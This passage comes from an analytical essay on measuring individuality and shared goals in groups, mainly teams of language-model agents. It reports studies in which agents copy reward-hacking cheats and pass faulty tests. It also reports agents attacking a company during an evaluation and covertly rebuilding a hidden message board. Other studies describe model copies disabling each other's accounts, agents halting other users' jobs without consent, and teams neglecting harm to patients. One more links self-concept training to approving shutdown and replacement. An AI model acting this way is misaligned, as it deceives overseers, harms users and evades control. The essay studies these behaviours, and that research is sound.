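The first term, A\*, is how well the system predicts itself. The second, nC, is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system's state, so it measures new information flowing in from outside. We can also give the environment credit first:

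I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

The last term, A, is what the system's own state adds for someone who already knows the environment. Four simple systems, each with two equally likely states, show how the measures differ:

| How the system behaves | A\* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state in a random environment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies a random environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
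| Switches state whenever a random signal arrives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always matches a stable environment | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last system could be a thermometer in a room that stays warm or stays cold. Its present reading predicts its next one, but only because the room's temperature persists. A\* is one bit for the thermometer, while A is zero. The records can't show which value is right, but an observer could warm the thermometer by hand and see whether the room warms too.

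The journal version, which has the same title, changes the interpretation of these numbers. In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues called A\* and A two kinds of autonomy and expected a colony to have a high A\* − A. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) instead call A\* *organismal* individuality, A *colonial* individuality and nC *environmental determination*. They also show that A\* − A equals shared information minus synergy. A system that depends on synergy with its surroundings therefore has a low A\* − A, as in the third row of the table, whereas the 2014 paper described it as high. "Colonial" here refers to continual interaction with the environment, as in many microbes, so a high A doesn't show that the system has members.

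To find a boundary, the observer starts with a small system and moves variables into it from the environment. When a set of variables ΔS moves in and E′ remains outside, the inflow becomes

nC′ = nC − I(Sₙ₊₁; ΔSₙ | Sₙ) + I(ΔSₙ₊₁; E′ₙ | ΔSₙ, Sₙ₊₁, Sₙ)

The second term subtracts what the old system was receiving from the new part, and the third adds what the new part receives from outside. In the coding team, the manager's next message depends heavily on the coders' reports, so a system made up of the manager alone has a large inflow of information. Including the coders removes that inflow but adds whatever they hear from their human reviewer. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that if A\* rises and nC falls, the larger system is probably closer to the real individual.

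However, A\* and A can never fall when the system grows. Two ant colonies on different continents together predict their joint future better than either does alone, because each predicts its own. The 2020 paper says that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size, but doesn't specify one. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule, under which a set of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse. That rule requires a measure that can fall as species are added, so A\* alone is not enough. The search for a boundary can also be enormous. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide system from environment, which is 1,022 for ten variables and over a billion for thirty.

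Krakauer and colleagues admit that they have no general method for choosing the variables or the time scale. Someone who checked the coding team every second would mostly see no change, while someone who checked once a month would find it doing a different job each time. Krakauer and colleagues hope the search for individuals will itself help identify suitable variables and time scales, but they leave the algorithm for future work.

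A system can also be predictable from its own past without having a goal. The current state of a pendulum clock, for example, predicts its future states extremely well. Krakauer and colleagues add that living individuals correct errors in their internal states, but their formulas don't test for error correction. To test for it, an observer would still have to disturb the system, as with the hole in the termite mound.

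They also compare their approach with Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which separates an organism from its surroundings with a *Markov blanket*. This is a set of variables whose state, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about the inside from the outside. It suggests a check for the coding team: if the team's incoming and outgoing messages form a blanket, I(inside; outside | messages) should be close to zero. A larger value may mean that the tester has missed a channel, such as a reviewer who edits files directly. The check helps to find a boundary but not a goal, because a thermostat's sensor and switch can form a blanket too.

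### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied measures of synergy to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents then learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size.

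On a web page summarising the work, Riedl (2026) gives an example in which ten agents' guesses must add up to 55. If they all guess 5, the total is 50, and if they all guess 6, it is 60. Agents that reason identically can alternate between these totals forever. They reach 55 only if some guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the Plain condition, agents were instructed to search by guessing the middle of the remaining range. In the Persona condition, each agent also had an invented identity, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the ToM ("theory of mind") condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". This instruction is a fairly direct request for coordination. No condition included the instruction without the personas, so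 we can't tell from this experiment whether the instruction would have worked alone.

The measures use each agent's guess minus an equal share of the target, Xₖ, and the group's total error, V. Riedl sorted both into "high" and "low" because the games were short. He then calculated three things:

- The *practical criterion* is I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁). It is positive if the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate predictions added together.
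- *Emergence capacity* is the synergy between two agents' present guesses about both of their next guesses. The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs.
- The *coalition test* uses I₃, the information that three agents' guesses carry about the group's next error, and G₃, which is I₃ minus the information from the best pair among them. The scores are medians over all 120 threes.

The practical criterion comes from the theory of *causal emergence*, in which a group-level quantity is emergent if it predicts the future in a way that the separate parts cannot. The word "causal" can mislead, because the calculation uses only the order of events. The criterion also subtracts redundant information once for every agent, so a negative score is inconclusive. For example, if ten agents swing between high and low together, the group's error predicts its own next value perfectly, but so does each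 agent's guess, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

Emergence capacity has the opposite weakness: it can be positive even when the agents are not connected. Suppose two agents never influence each other, and each one's last guess carries 1 bit about its own next guess. The two last guesses together carry 2 bits about the pair's next guesses, and each carries 1 bit alone. If redundancy is taken as the smaller of the two individual values, it is 1 bit, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Riedl used two definitions of redundancy, and both give this answer. The result therefore depends on a good comparison case.

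### What the shuffles remove

Short records make unrelated things look related. Over ten rounds, two independent coins will seem to share a little under a tenth of a bit of information on average. Riedl therefore compared each group's scores with those from *null models*, which were shuffled copies of the group's own data. The *p-value* is the fraction of shuffled copies that score at least as high as the real data, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

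One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, so the group's total stays the same but no agent keeps a consistent role. The other shuffle changes the timing, and Riedl describes it in two ways. In the main text, it disrupts the alignment between agents but preserves each agent's pattern over time. In the appendix, it rearranges blocks of rounds for all agents together, which keeps them aligned within each block but breaks up their individual patterns.

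The difference matters for the two unconnected agents because shuffled copies that keep each agent's habits contain the same false synergy as the real data, so the comparison cancels it out. If the shuffle breaks up those habits, the real data can show more synergy than the copies without any coordination. Riedl partly addresses this with another baseline, a simulated agent that mechanically halves the range, and tests whether the groups show more synergy than such agents would produce.

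The main results were:

| | Plain | Persona | ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value for the practical criterion, all groups | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| p-value for I₃, all groups | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Only the ToM groups showed stable coordination related to the target, as measured by I₃, but they also had the weakest evidence of synergy. Their G₃ was close to zero, so the best pair of agents predicted the group's error about as well as three did. Riedl concludes that the ToM agents aligned with the common feedback, which made the group "robust but informationally redundant". He writes on his web page that emergence capacity was significantly higher in the ToM condition, but the figures in the paper suggest the opposite.

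The results for emergence capacity also changed with the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and used the mechanical baseline, only the ToM groups passed (p = 0.025). When he kept the three levels but only removed trends over time instead of using the mechanical baseline, the other two conditions passed and ToM failed (p = 0.991). Riedl regards the mechanical baseline as the stricter test and attributes the failure to sparse data. He may be right, but an observer who had chosen the second method in advance could have reached the opposite conclusion about which prompt produces synergy.

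Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so the more stable coordination had no clear benefit. Riedl did find that groups with both more synergy and more redundancy in the first ten rounds were more likely to succeed, although neither predicted success alone. The ToM prompt may have improved success indirectly, through synergy, but the estimated effect just missed significance (p = 0.053).

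### Why so few groups were significant

On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of the groups had p-values below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance. Yet the joint p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ in every condition.

These figures can both be correct, because the joint test uses all the p-values and not just the small ones. *Fisher's method* adds them up as

−2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If there is no effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each adds 2 on average to the joint statistic. Suppose 7 of 200 groups have p-values spread evenly below 0.05, and the other 193 have p-values spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.4. Only 3.5% are significant, but the joint p-value is about 10⁻¹⁶, because chance would put about 120 groups above 0.4 and none are. Almost every group deviates slightly in the same direction, though few deviate by much.

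A weak but real effect in most groups is one explanation, but such an effect would normally also push more than 5% of groups below 0.05. The shuffled scores may instead be slightly too low on average and too widely spread, perhaps because shuffling removes the agents' own habits. This bias would be very hard to detect in one group but would have a large effect on the combined result for 600. Another possible cause is a p-value of exactly zero, which a group can get by scoring higher than every shuffled copy. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so a few such groups could dominate the sum unless the analyst corrects for it.

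Riedl also subtracted the median of its shuffled copies from each score and tested whether the corrected scores were typically above zero. They were in all three conditions, which makes it less likely that a few extreme groups produced the joint result. This check would not remove a bias in the shuffling itself.

The practical criterion is not much use for classifying a single team. It flags a smaller share of groups than its false alarm rate, so a positive result means very little. Emergence capacity does better, finding a significant result in about 32% of groups, but only if the shuffle preserves each agent's habits.

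### Stable roles

Riedl tested for roles separately, by fitting statistical models to the guesses. The simplest lets the guesses vary only from round to round. The next lets each agent be consistently higher or lower than the others:

guess = average + effect of the round + effect of the agent + noise

The last model also lets agents change at different speeds. If a model with differences between agents fits significantly better than one without, the group counts as differentiated. More groups passed in the Persona condition than in the Plain one, and more still in the ToM condition. The particular personas in a group made no detectable difference, so the agents seem to have needed only something to distinguish them.

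Differences between agents do not have to be useful, however. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, had significant differences in 80–92% of its groups, but very few of them found the target:

| Model | Success: Plain / Persona / ToM | Practical criterion, joint p | I₃, joint p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | 1.000 | below 0.001 |
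| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | 0.015 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | 0.662 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | 0.0002 | 1.000 |

The joint test for emergence capacity was highly significant for all four models. Results for the practical criterion were much less consistent. There, 3.3% of the Llama 8B groups were individually significant, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, yet the joint p-value for Llama 8B was 1, so the share of significant groups is a poor guide to the joint result.

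The I₃ results count against reading it as a sign of goal-directed coordination. Llama 8B groups mostly got stuck alternating between guesses that were too high and too low, yet their I₃ was significant, perhaps because a regular alternation is easy to predict. Qwen3 groups often succeeded, but their I₃ was not significant. Riedl suggests that this is because Qwen3 agents got caught in loops while reasoning about each other. He had to add a line to their prompt telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it, which also makes their results harder to compare with those of the other models.

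*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) reports the closest later experiment, which uses the same kind of game but doesn't repeat the information tests. The experiment compared several language models with human groups of 2 to 17 players. When the feedback gave the size of the error, human groups typically corrected about 77% of it in the next round, while the models overshot, correcting about 139%. People also changed their guesses less often. No language model kept the same guess throughout a game with numerical feedback, but 19% of people in the largest groups did, which left the other players a smaller problem to solve.

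### Synergy without a common goal

A player who never changes their guess has zero entropy, so they carry no information about anything. All of Riedl's information measures would score that player's contribution as zero, although the group may reach its target because that player holds still. These measures can therefore miss members who help a group pursue its goal.

Identical members have the same problem. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. Eight rowers pulling in time will have a lot of redundancy and perhaps no synergy. Redundancy can even help a group keep to its goal, because the others carry on if one member drops out, whereas losing a single member can destroy synergy.

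Synergy does not require a common goal either. Suppose Ann wins a pound from Ben whenever their coins differ and loses a pound to him whenever they match. If both choose at random, the lamp still carries 1 bit about who wins, all of it from synergy between the coins, even though Ann and Ben want opposite results. The calculation is unchanged because mutual information depends on the players' choices, not their goals.

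Agents can also depend on each other without knowing it. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave two agents half of a calculation each. In one example, one agent had to add up the digits of 659838 and the other those of 861298. Both then had to report the product of the two sums, 39 × 34 = 1,326, though neither had the other's number. Each agent was told it had its own storage space, and no prompt mentioned other agents, but the two shared the space with each other and with two agents working on unrelated problems. The agents saved their own results, found the missing ones when they checked the space again, and used them.

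With shared storage, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version of the experiment that another researcher built independently. When Abrahamsson and colleagues kept the same instructions but made each agent's storage private, joint success fell to zero in both versions. This test gives stronger evidence than shuffling the records afterwards, because it removes the real connection between the agents. It shows that the agents relied on the shared storage to succeed, but each may still have been pursuing only its own answer.

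A tester could also help separate these possibilities by telling both agents about the arrangement, waiting until one has read its partner's result, and then deleting the result that agent had saved for its partner. An agent that wants only its own answer has no more use for the storage and can submit, while one that wants both answers to be right should check that its partner has what it needs and save the result again.

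## Do teams of AI agents act on a shared goal?

In 2026 researchers tested many teams of language-model agents, mostly to find out how well the teams worked or how safely they behaved. They didn't run the test that Jørgensen and colleagues ran on simulated countries, which fits a goal to the whole group and measures how well that goal predicts the group's behaviour. So any evidence about unified goals has to come from experiments designed for other purposes.

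Experimenters usually supply the goal, which makes this question hard to answer. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) makes this point about studies of how norms arise among language models, in which prompts told each agent what to maximise. If all the members follow the same instruction, each may be pursuing the same goal individually, like people who all run to a shelter when it rains. We learn more when a team departs from its instructions or when its members have different ones.

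### What gets lost when a team divides the work

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", whose members have different roles and communicate while working towards a common goal. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals and were based on cases in which US regulators had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted more customers and higher profits. This task was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which regulators had accused of pursuing the same goals through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks asked for software. One program recommended news articles, and misinformation attracted the most views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

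With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations met the business goals better than single agents did, but followed Anthropic's published rules for the model's behaviour less closely. A language model graded the consulting proposals for ethics on a seven-point scale, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Single agents refused the job more often, and refusals earned full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals also judged the organisations' work less ethical.

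Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering ethics. Agents that objected had little influence because their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mainly from agents willing to help. In the news task, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capitals, while the organisations mostly used a language model alone.

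Each agent had its own reason to drop the objectors, since it had a section to finish and needed replies from people who would contribute. Dropping them also looks a little like policing in a bee colony, as if the organisation were removing resistance to its goal of profit. A tester could compare these explanations by adding a colleague who refuses for an unrelated reason, such as missing data. If the others drop that colleague too, they are avoiding unhelpful correspondents, and we don't need a group preference for profit to explain why they dropped the objectors.

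The lost safeguards have a similarly ordinary explanation. When the manager divided up the task, the ethical constraints didn't reach every agent that needed them. The organisation failed to pass on a goal it was supposed to have, which is different from acquiring a new one.

The ethics gap also varied more between models than one would expect if organisations in general favoured profit. With Opus 4.5, the gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at about 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with GPT models, but those comparisons are weaker because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't send its emails in the right format.

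### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group sometimes fail to act because each assumes somebody else will. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this *diffusion of responsibility* in agents that would prevent a harm if working alone.

The experiment reused the news and sepsis tasks, with explicit targets. In the sepsis task, 28 of the 100 test patients had the disease. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 patients to meet the first target, for an average cost of (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much of each target to give up.

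With some models, a team of one manager and eight coders caught far fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models ranged from 12 to 17. There was no clear trend with model capability.

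From the sepsis scores alone, the Mythos Preview team looks like an agent that cares more about money than a single copy of the model does. To examine this, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. They then estimated how much better other arrangements did than the basic team, before and after adjusting for these three behaviours:

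| Arrangement | Extra cases caught (percentage points) | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The adjustment removes 84% of the single agent's advantage, which suggests that teams that tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it did nearly as well as a single agent. Attempted fixes account for most of the reduction. Adjusting only for testing and noticing harm leaves an advantage of 16.8 points, and also adjusting for attempted fixes lowers it to 3.9. So failing to look for harm wasn't the basic team's main problem. Agents in teams were also more likely to ignore a harm they had noticed, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. Diffusion of responsibility would produce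 this pattern, but so would a team that knew about the harm and preferred the savings, and we can't tell from these figures which happened.

Nobody assigned the three behaviours at random, so they may partly reflect something else about the better runs. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

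The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. With Mythos Preview, having a lead brought testing and the discovery of harm back to about the single agent's level. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, did not have this effect, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Using both was most reliable, while a lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

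Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem it saw, in any part of the code. This did not close the gap in the sepsis task. Although every coder had the goal, the team didn't reliably pursue it, whereas a team in which one coder had the job mostly did.

That fits Pettit's view that a group can have a goal without every member sharing it. It also fits a simpler description, where the lead is the agent and the others are its assistants, as in a committee where one member makes every decision. Removing the lead halfway through would help show which description is right, because a team with its own goal should find another way to get the safety work done.

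Dividing roles among agents can also make a system stricter than its members. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts documents, another checks the claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Given a task it could complete only by making things up, the system moved over five rounds from fabrication towards refusing and suggesting alternatives, although no agent had an instruction to refuse. The checker's ordinary job may explain this result, since repeated rejections leave the drafting agent few other options. The result also comes from observing a working system, with no comparison group.

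### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also come to behave alike by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments using programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that singled out that test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

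When the main model tested, gpt-5.6-luna, ran as agents working alone, they cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

We might see the same thing if the team shared the goal of getting its work accepted, but much of the effect doesn't depend on a team. When the cheat appeared in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared as a teammate's. With an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents still cheated after being told in one sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

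Vaid suggests two explanations, both about how each agent reads the record. An agent may take an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, or may learn from it how to pass. Whether the cheat is marked as accepted matters, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But permission can't explain all of the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

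A goal that belongs to the team should also persist through a new task and a change of members. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. The tendency to cheat seems to have stayed mostly within each agent's own conversation.

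Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The cheating on the first problem spread widely but did not give the network a lasting aim.

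The members' own dispositions also matter. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

A variation on the experiment could distinguish copying from a common goal more directly. Each agent in Vaid's teams submitted its own program, so each had its own reason to pass. A tester could instead tell the agents that the team needs only one accepted program. Once a teammate's program had passed, an agent pursuing the team's goal would have no reason to cheat, but an agent that was only copying its teammates would probably still cheat.

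During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and coordinated through a hidden message board. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that well-behaved systems can form harmful collectives, and quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, offers two overlapping interpretations. Contact with the others may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm itself may count as an agent that was less aligned than its members.

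The best evidence for a collective agent is probably that OpenAI unknowingly cleared the agents' message board and the agents eventually set it up again, much as termites repair a mound. But the agents seem to have sought each other out mainly when they were stuck on their tasks, and the board helped them, so we would expect them to rebuild it even if each agent was pursuing only its own goal. Agents giving up their own tasks for one the group assigned would be stronger evidence. Anderson considers how readily they would do this an important open question.

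### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

In many real settings, nobody gives the agents a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different users, and compared teams with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everyone. In its 77 scenarios, the users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline.

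The coordinator generally did better. With the shared computing budget, it achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other and 7% for teams that couldn't communicate. In larger teams, many agents did nothing.

These scores measure only performance. The code queue is better evidence about goals because it shows which work the teams put first. Four users each wanted a fix included, and some fixes were worth more than others. For any two included fixes, a random order would put the more valuable one first half the time. The coordinator did so in 97–100% of pairs and the teams in only 19–49%, so the teams showed no sign of ranking the work by its value to the group.

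When Paliskara and colleagues supplied the missing ranking by telling the agents the release manager's priorities, and also added a team lead, the teams achieved 97% of the best possible value, slightly more than the coordinator. Opus 5 agents who knew the priorities did about as well without a lead. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the original coordinator's 84.3%. So a team whose agents serve separate users can act on common priorities, but in these cases somebody had to provide them.

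Conflict between agents can even raise a group's score. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A test that judged unity by the group's total output would therefore count the interference as evidence of unity.

Sharing a model does not give agents a shared goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The copies disabled each other's accounts, killed competing processes and disguised their own code. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended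 in a truce.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the three agents held a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. The losers then gave up their users' instructions and let the winner, which was writing in Rust, keep the codebase. This is close to Ngo's idea of a coalition whose members agree on a procedure, although the Rust agent had looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. Settling one dispute doesn't make the three a lasting agent. A further test would be to give them a new disagreement and see whether they use the tournament again when a different agent is likely to win.

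### Do groups respond to what is at stake?

A group with a goal should change its behaviour when the goal no longer requires it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests this with a game in which players contribute their own money towards a shared target. If the group misses the target, everyone may lose what they have left. When the risk of loss is zero, contributing helps nobody, yet most of the models still contributed roughly a fair share. High-risk games alone therefore can't show whether a group is protecting its wealth or following a fixed habit of contributing a fair share.

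A group's success can change without a change in its goal. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs only if at least six requests went to resource A and at least two to resource B. The researchers showed all nine members of a group the same random number in one test and gave each member a different number in another. Across 24 groups, the total number of requests to A hardly changed, at 158 out of 216 with different numbers against 160 in the comparison. But the different numbers mixed the choices within each group enough for nine of the 24 groups to complete all eight jobs. Random numbers can stop agents from all making the same choice, but they don't give the group a shared goal.

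Asking agents to work together may not be enough to unite them. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports an experiment with 25 agents who shared a digital canvas. Each controlled a small square, could see the whole picture, and had instructions to do something together with the others. Each drew an elaborate design and explained it well, but the canvas as a whole was a jumble. Anthropic saw the opposite problem when 30 agents began building a game at the same time and 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. They chose the same name because they were so similar, without planning to.

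### Can a society of agents outperform its best member?

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured collective intelligence on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. They compared the group's performance with that of its best member working alone. They posted problems through accounts that looked like ordinary members and waited for the others to respond.

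Of the 2,158 expert-level questions, the hardest problems, discussions on MoltBook got 0.14% right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone got 15.7% right. Most of this difference arose because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. Of the 35 questions that did receive comments, the discussions got 8.6% right, and at least one commenter was right on 11.4%. Two leading models working alone scored 14.3% and 20.0% on the same questions.

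Even when the tasks were easier, most posts got no replies from other agents. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level maths problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Only ten posts got replies from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempted solutions were correct. They also posted 50 counting games in which an agent only had to give the next number. Thirty-five got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

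MoltBook therefore failed this test of collective intelligence, mainly because its members rarely engaged with each other. They could still share a goal, since a group busy with its own affairs might ignore a stranger's maths problem. But discussions elsewhere on the platform were also shallow, rarely going beyond a single round of replies. Agents that don't build on each other's messages would find it hard to form a joint plan there, or adapt it when circumstances changed.

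Smaller groups can do much better, depending on what they are compared with. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the ones every member knew favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17–36%. The Mythos 5 groups did worse than a single agent with all the facts, which was right nearly every time, but they probably did better than their members could have done separately, because a member who knew only its own share of the facts would often have been misled.

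Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and share what they found on a forum. The agents, which ran on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws. Independent agents found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computing and searched fewer places. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they used a similar amount of computing per flaw. The agents on the forum also built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. They might have divided the work for the team's benefit, or each might have settled on whatever it found easiest. If someone removed all the specialists in one kind of flaw, a team with a common goal should send other agents to replace them.

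## Who belongs to the group when copies of a model, companies and people work together?

Anyone who removes a member to see whether the others take over its work must already know who the members are. For a committee, a list of names is usually enough. Membership is harder to determine for AI agents, because one set of trained weights can run as thousands of instances, any instance can start sub-agents, and people supply instructions and approvals. Information measures applied to records of activity can suggest where the group's boundary lies, but an observer still has to choose what to record.

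*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem of deciding who belongs to the group with a story set in 2030. An app built on Anthropic's model Claude offers to speed up someone's internet connection. It starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on a different model, and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the version of Claude recorded in the logs.

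If we count by model, the 18 instances of Claude are one agent and the other systems are separate, even though all of them worked on the same job. Counting by instance gives dozens of agents, most of which lasted only minutes. Arbel and colleagues prefer to count by goals, treating any collection of AI systems that acts toward relatively coherent ends as an agent. They compare this with John Locke's view that beliefs and desires belong to the same thinker if they work together in the right way. Unlike some philosophers of personal identity, they don't require consciousness or a continuous body.

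Counting agents by their goals leaves some cases open. If a developer gradually replaces an agent's weights, instructions and memory, it is unclear how much can change before it is no longer the same agent. If someone copies an agent halfway through a job, both copies have an equal claim to be the original. Arbel and colleagues also point out that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

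### Are copies of a model like clones?

Clones cooperate because their evolutionary interests coincide. Copies of a model have the same dispositions, but not necessarily the same interests. Two copies disposed to complete whatever task they receive will work against each other when their tasks conflict. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. The two might be content as long as the user gets some flight, or they might fight over the destination. When Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions for the same program, they disabled each other's accounts.

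Copies can conflict even if their instructions are identical. Some goals are *indexical*, meaning they count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, two copies that each want to be the one who helps a user are rivals, though they could divide the work if they only wanted the user to get help.

Training could make copies more like clones. Developers who reward each copy for its own task favour weights that do that task well. Rewarding a team of copies for its joint result would instead favour weights that help the team, much as selection between clonal groups favours genes that help the group. Copies trained as a team would probably cooperate more, at least on tasks like those in training.

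It may also matter what a model regards as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on different descriptions of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each description came in 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgments. Hao and Ho then told each model about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was itself. They also asked whether it would approve a plan to shut it down and give its work to a replacement. These are the averages over the five models:

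| What "I" refers to | Calls the identical deployment itself | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Without special training, the models almost never regarded an identical deployment as themselves, and they were slightly more willing to give their work to a stranger than to a copy. Sharing weights was therefore not enough to make them identify with each other. Training on the first four descriptions also increased how often models approved an extra copy of themselves that did not help with the task, from 15% to 42–53%.

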